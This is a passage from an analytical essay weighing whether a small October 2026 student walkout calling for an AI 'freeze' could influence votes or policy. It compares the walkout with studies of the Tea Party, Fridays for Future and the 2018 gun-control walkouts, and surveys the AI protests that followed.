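That could happen as easily on a campus as in a county seat, and two dozen students who meet outside an office and keep meeting are a real gain for an organization less than two months old. The walkout's effect on votes, however, was probably tiny. The Tea Party result was for an extra 0.1% of the American population, which would now be about 340,000 people, while even a generous estimate for the walkout is under 4,000. If the result carried over in proportion, the walkout would have moved the national vote by about 0.02 points.

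It is also unclear in which direction the walkout would move votes or policy. Tea Party protesters knew to vote Republican, and members of Congress could please them by opposing spending bills. Students who wanted a freeze had no party to vote for, and members of Congress rarely get to vote on frontier AI.

The study does suggest that a protest with wealthy sponsors can still change politics, so the walkout could be astroturf and still be effective. Economists who applied the weather method to the 2017 Women's March also found that larger protests in a county raised turnout at the next election and increased the vote share of candidates from historically underrepresented groups.

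### School strikes for the climate

Fridays for Future, the school strikes that Greta Thunberg inspired, are a closer match for a student walkout. *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024) uses data on nearly 4,000 climate protests in Germany. It combines these with cell phone data to estimate how many more people than usual traveled from each county to a place with a protest that day. This method counts students in their home county even if they took the train to a rally in the next city, which a local headcount would not do.

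The Green Party gained more where more young people had taken part. In counties where participation was one standard deviation higher, its vote share rose by 0.76 percentage points more, compared with an average share of 15.4%. Turnout barely changed, so the gain came mostly from people who switched parties.

Fabel and colleagues also used rainfall, on the first global strike day in March 2019. Their preferred model estimated a Green gain of 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 0.85. A more standard calculation gave a larger estimate, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The evidence that the strikes caused the Green gains is therefore weaker than the evidence for the effect of the Tea Party protests.

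Most of the strikers were too young to vote, so they had to influence people who could. Survey data linked protest to voting intentions only among parents with children of about the strikers' age. Green members of parliament became 18% more likely to post about the climate when protest in their constituencies was one standard deviation higher, and local newspapers printed 9% more about it. American college students can vote but often live far from home, which weakens their influence on their parents. The high school students from LaGuardia might have more influence on theirs.

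The bigger difference is that the German students kept striking, mostly on Fridays, for a year. By late January 2019, around 50,000 people had protested in about 50 places. That is the same number of places that KQED reported for the October walkout, but at least 13 times as many people as probably took part in it. Over that year, the share of Germans who named the environment among the country's most pressing issues rose from about 10% to almost 60%.

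Thunberg began alone, so a small first protest can still grow into a movement. But her example is misleading because researchers study the protests that grew, and much less is known about the many that ended after one afternoon. Anyone who judged the walkout only by the Tea Party and Fridays for Future would expect too much of it.

### The 2018 walkouts over guns

American students staged a far larger walkout on 14 March 2018, a month after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The youth branch of the Women's March, one of Irreplaceable's partners in 2026, helped coordinate the 2018 walkout. Organizers estimated that nearly a million students left class at about 3,000 schools.

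Florida raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21 and allowed courts to take guns from people they considered dangerous. The governor signed that law on 9 March, five days before the walkout, so the walkout can't be credited for it. Parkland students had already gone to the state capital to lobby for the law, which may well have helped. Congress did not pass a major gun law until June 2022, after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas.

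The 2018 student walkout may have had a large effect on youth turnout, but that effect is hard to measure. According to the Census Bureau, turnout among citizens aged 18 to 29 rose from 20% in the 2014 midterms to 36% in 2018. Turnout rose in every age group, however, and strong feelings about President Trump probably explain much of the increase. Students also walked out almost everywhere on the same day, which leaves few places without a protest for comparison.

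Those students could point to a recent tragedy, and their demands, such as background checks, were easy to understand. The students of October 2026 were far fewer, and their demands were more technical and concerned a disaster that had not happened, so they had less reason to expect a quick response from Congress.

None of this research is about AI. An experiment could test the advocates' disagreement by showing some people a news report about a protest for a freeze and others a report on AI that mentions no protest, then asking both groups what they want Congress to do. Researchers could also vary whether the protesters talked about extinction or jobs. The most useful result would be how Republicans react. The earlier studies give the skeptics some support here, since the Tea Party mainly helped Republicans and Fridays for Future helped the Greens. Protest is a risky way to pursue a law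 that needs support from both parties if it works largely by strengthening one of them.

### What happened after 20 October

The walkout took place two weeks before the midterm elections and was almost certainly too small to affect them. The clearest support from members of Congress, including the Sanders-Casar bill, came before the walkout. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its expiry would be weak evidence that the protest failed, because the group's own plan does not expect a law before 2029.

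Anthropic took its steps toward a slowdown in November, after the walkout, but Amodei had been arguing for slower progress since September. His stated views and the September warnings explain the company's behavior much better than a rally of two dozen people outside a competitor's office.

More protests followed. The rally at Anthropic's share sale was well attended, and Tadepalli noted signs reading "freeze AI now". The walkout may have popularized that phrase, although protesters could easily have thought of it themselves. On 21 November PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally for a moratorium on advanced AI, far more than reporters counted at any site in October. Jordan Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that hundreds marched through central London on 5 December behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Their demands included a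 halt to the expansion of data centers.

Elliot Callender, 22, took the more drastic step of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He began in late November and was on the tenth day when Pho wrote about it on 2 December. He listed eight conditions and promised to stop if anyone met one of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). He also wanted a warning that "AI might kill everyone".

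Effective altruists had been skeptical of this tactic before. In a discussion on their forum, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a commenter argued that such a strike could not force the company to do anything and would reach only people who already agreed. The commenter also did not expect AI safety to become a major public concern soon. That prediction looks wrong after September, though much more because of Coxon's resignation than because of any hunger strike.

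The walkout does not deserve credit for this wave of protest. PauseAI was not one of its partners, British groups organized the London march, and the organizers of the rally at Anthropic planned it only a couple of days ahead to fit the company's timetable. All of them could draw on the same alarm that had helped Irreplaceable. The walkout may have encouraged some people to attend, and interviews or sign-up records could show how many.

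The weather method would not help much here, because about 50 small sites are too few. A simpler test would be to return to SUNY Purchase, Fordham and the other campuses in the spring and see whether the students who walked out have formed groups that still meet. If the Tea Party is a good guide, those groups would matter more than the size of the October crowd. Irreplaceable will need such groups for the coalition it plans for 2027.
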